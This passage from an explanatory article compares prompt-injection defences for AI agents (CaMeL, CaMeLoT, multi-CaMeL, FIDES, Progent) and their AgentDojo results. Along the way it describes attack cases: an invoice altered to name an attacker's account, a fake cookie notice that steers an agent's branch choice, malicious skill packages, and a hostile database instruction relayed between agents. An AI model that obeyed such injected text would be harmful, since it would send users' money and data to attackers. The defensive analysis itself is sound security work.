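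Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model also removes the protection.

### A sound plan with a harmful value

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.

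If an attacker can edit the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

Security researchers distinguish control flow (which steps a program takes, and in what order) from data flow (which values move between the steps). Willison's proposal protects only the control flow. Parameterised queries have a similar gap, since they stop an order number from being run as a command but don't check whether it is the right order number.

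### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available skills. It then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone has opened an email or file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and asks for an answer of a set type, such as an email address.
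4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each skill call, the interpreter runs a policy check on the skill, the values and their tags.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of CaMeL's policies, which allows a change of bank password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the call and returns the reason "The password does not come from the user."

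Tags also carry over to new values. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the usual rules for this. If a program computes *c* from *a* and *b*, then

sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

For example, if Ana and Ben may read one report, and Ben and Priya may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If a stranger wrote either report, the summary is untrusted.

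The quarantined model may still follow instructions in hostile text, but the most it can do is return an incorrect value, and the tag shows that the value came from an untrusted source. The policy check therefore doesn't need to recognise the attack.

### Paying an invoice that names the wrong account

Suppose the manager of the online shop asks the agent to pay the March invoice from Lakeside, a supplier. Someone has altered the invoice so that it names their own bank account. The privileged model hasn't seen the invoice and writes this program:

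```
invoice = read_file("lakeside-march")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter records the following:

| Value | Content | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | lakeside-march | The manager's request | The shop |
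| invoice | The text of the invoice | The file (untrusted) | The shop and Lakeside |
| account | Account ending 9902 | The file, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | The shop and Lakeside |
| amount | $1,200 | The file, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | The shop and Lakeside |

Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments: neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This payment breaks both parts of the rule, so the interpreter stops before the last line. It could report, "Payment refused. The account number and the amount come from the invoice."

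The rule would refuse an honest invoice for the same reason, because it checks where the number came from and not whether it is correct. A shop that pays invoices every week could have the program take the account from its own supplier records:

```
account = get_supplier_account("Lakeside")
```

The false number on the invoice then doesn't affect where the money goes. This works only if neither suppliers nor the agent can edit the records. The amount still comes from the invoice, so the shop could either relax that part of the rule for small payments and set a spending limit, or ask the manager to confirm each amount.

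### When the supplier really has changed banks

Lakeside may also have moved to a new bank and printed the new account number on its invoice. The tags are then exactly the same as in the fraud, so the interpreter can't tell the two cases apart. Willison explains that CaMeL can ask the user to approve a recipient it doesn't know. A helpful prompt for the manager would be:

> Pay $1,200 to the account ending 9902? This number comes from the invoice. Your records list an account ending 4471 for Lakeside.

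The manager can phone Lakeside to check, using a number from the shop's records instead of one on the invoice. If the change is real, the manager can update the records, and the next invoice won't need a prompt.

Ordinary code can write this prompt from the tags and the records, so a misled model can't leave out the warning. The shop should reserve such prompts for unusual cases, like a changed account, to limit approval fatigue.

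### What AgentDojo tests

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to measure both how useful an agent is and how well it resists indirect prompt injection. The first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. One of them asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Each setting also has several attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker, and the benchmark combines every task with every goal in the same setting:

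| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether the money has left the account. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too.

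### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

The CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other teams support that claim for security but show a considerable loss of usefulness.

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, and they had an interest in their own system doing well, so 29 may understate what CaMeL can do.

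When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. It completed 28 of 40 office tasks, but only 6 of 16 banking tasks and 6 of 21 Slack tasks. They didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so their test doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused. In 22 tasks, both CaMeL and their own extension of it allowed the program to run, but the program didn't do what the user wanted. They expect fewer such failures with a model that plans better.

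*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) directly compares task completion with and without CaMeL. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is a co-author. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their makers have since released better models, for which the drop may be smaller.

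They also tested attacks on a version of AgentDojo for several agents. Without CaMeL, the attack success rate averaged 12.9%, but was 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and doesn't show immunity to attackers who adapt. AgentDojo therefore can't show how much security CaMeL adds to a strong model. The better reason to expect CaMeL to withstand new attacks is that the privileged model writes the program before reading any text the attacker controls.

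### Extra computation

CaMeL needs an additional model call each time a program queries the quarantined model. The CaMeL researchers suggest using a smaller, cheaper model for these calls, because extracting an account number is easier than writing a program. The smaller model could run on the user's computer, so the company that provides the privileged model would never see the user's invoices or emails.

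Refusals can also waste computation, because CaMeL checks each action just before carrying it out, and a program may run for a long time before its last step breaks a rule. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs and has the privileged model repair any violations. This works only for rules that don't depend on facts the agent learns later, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as checks made before the program runs.

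### Who writes the rules

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the design requires users to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". For the four simulated settings in AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues had to reproduce 28 policies for skills that change something and tagging rules for 46 skills that only retrieve information. A real company may have many more skills, and it would have to revisit the rules whenever a skill changes.

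Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this and hopes for well-chosen defaults. A software company could supply a rule that payments go only to recorded suppliers, but each shop would still have to decide who may edit the records.

CaMeL also judges one call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. CaMeLoT can check this because it examines every path through the program. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, it caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the plans to show what CaMeL can't express, so the test doesn't measure how often such problems occur.

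### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

If a user asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, the privileged model can't write the program without the list's contents. It can include conditions in advance, such as booking a hotel only if its rating is above 4, but it can't add a new kind of action after the program has started.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. They do in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. This may help explain CaMeL's weak results in banking and Slack.

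Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined had this cause. In some others, an agent couldn't find the data it had been asked for and returned data for a different machine or period. The program continued because the privileged model's plan did not account for a substitution.

An agent that operates a computer screen has to plan for far more possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote branches for common events such as cookie notices and failed clicks. Its programs averaged about 41 skill calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

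### False content inside a permitted plan

An attacker who can't add an action may still influence which planned action the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Checking the page with a second vision model can catch some of these tricks, but Foerster and colleagues showed ways to fool such checks.

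The content of an answer can be false too. Costa and colleagues note that an email could cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the user would receive even though the program had broken no rules. In the bunq test, the harm came from a convincing message to the customer. CaMeL could label such a message as untrusted, but the assistant would also have to block it or show the label to the customer.

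Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that other researchers found in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks sources. Suppose the shop has two recorded accounts for Lakeside, and the program uses the second if the invoice mentions a move. Both account numbers come from trusted records, so the interpreter may label the chosen one as trusted even though the invoice determined the choice.

### Why a malicious skill package is harder to contain

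CaMeL treats the user's request and the agent's standing instructions as trusted. Skill packages are hard to classify as trusted or untrusted because, as in the SKILL-INJECT tests, a stranger may have written instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

If the privileged model reads a malicious package for paying invoices, it may write a program that also emails each invoice to the package's author. The author's address then appears in the program as if the user had asked for it. CaMeLoT, for instance, treats any text that the privileged model writes directly into a program as trusted, so its tags would mark the address as trusted and hide the attack.

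If only the quarantined model read the package, the package's instructions would stay out of the program, but the agent could no longer learn a new procedure from them. For a simple package, a developer could turn the procedure into a reviewed program that takes only values from the package.

Rules about who may read the data still help if they are strict enough. An invoice that only the shop and Lakeside may read shouldn't go to the package's author, whoever chose the address. In AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues allowed an email if either its recipients were allowed to read the contents or the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The malicious package would pass the second condition. Requiring both conditions would stop it, but would also prevent the manager from deliberately sharing an invoice with a new accountant until someone added the accountant to the list of readers.

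CaMeL checks the program that the privileged model writes, but it doesn't examine what a package's scripts do once they start, so the scripts still need a sandbox.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents can be unsafe together even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address.

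The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written instructions to the messaging agent, which trusted those instructions as if they came from its user. The messaging agent wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and to the attacker.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The coordinating agent can write "send the attached text to Julie", but must pass the text itself, in this case a summary, as a tagged value. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a skill's output.

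They tested this on their AgentDojo variant, which had 949 attack combinations for each model. The average attack success rate was 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and no attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Neither version used additional policies, so these results measure only the effect of separating instructions from data.

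### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that need to choose actions as they go. It tags data much as CaMeL does, but doesn't require a complete program at the start. The planning model sees trusted results directly, but FIDES replaces untrusted ones with variable names such as VAR1.

If the planning model needs information from hidden text, it can send a quarantined model a query with a restricted set of answers. To decide whether to create a calendar event, for example, it could have the quarantined model check whether an email contains a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no, so a hostile email can still make it wrong but can't use it to pass the planning model a new instruction, such as to send money.

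With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, by the researchers' own count. None succeeded when FIDES enforced its policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, the cost in completed tasks was:

| Setting | Ordinary agent without policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 54.3% |

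Weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, this is a fall from about 81% to 62%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner was also restricted by similar policies. They also note that querying the quarantined model adds delay and uses more tokens, and that they had not optimised the design for efficiency.

The policies used in the FIDES test would not have protected the shop from the altered invoice. The rule for sending money checks whether a trusted context led to the payment, but not where the account number came from. The manager asked for a payment, so FIDES could pass the attacker's account number to the payment skill without showing it to the planning model. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule if someone writes one.

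### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and puts a policy check between the agent and its skills. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which skills the agent may call and with which values. Ordinary code enforces the rules and blocks everything they don't allow.

The language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of action requests that the current policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be the proposed policy. Progent applies the change automatically only if

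*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares the old and new policies. If the new policy would allow anything the old one didn't, the change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed it. An owner can have a person decide on each one, or set Progent to accept or refuse them all.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had it accept every proposed expansion. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate was zero. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. *SecureClaw* reports that Progent completed 59 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but that more attacks succeeded against Progent.

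Progent is also easier to add to existing software. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two kits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands. In tests with these tools, attack success rates fell to around 1%. The tests don't show how Progent would perform in a company's daily work.

Progent does not track where data comes from, so the altered invoice could redirect the payment. If the first policy allows payments only to Lakeside's recorded account, paying a different one requires approval. But the language model may not have the account number in advance, so it may allow payments to any account. After reading the altered invoice, it could restrict payments to the attacker's account. Progent would apply this change without approval, because the new policy allows fewer payments than the old one.
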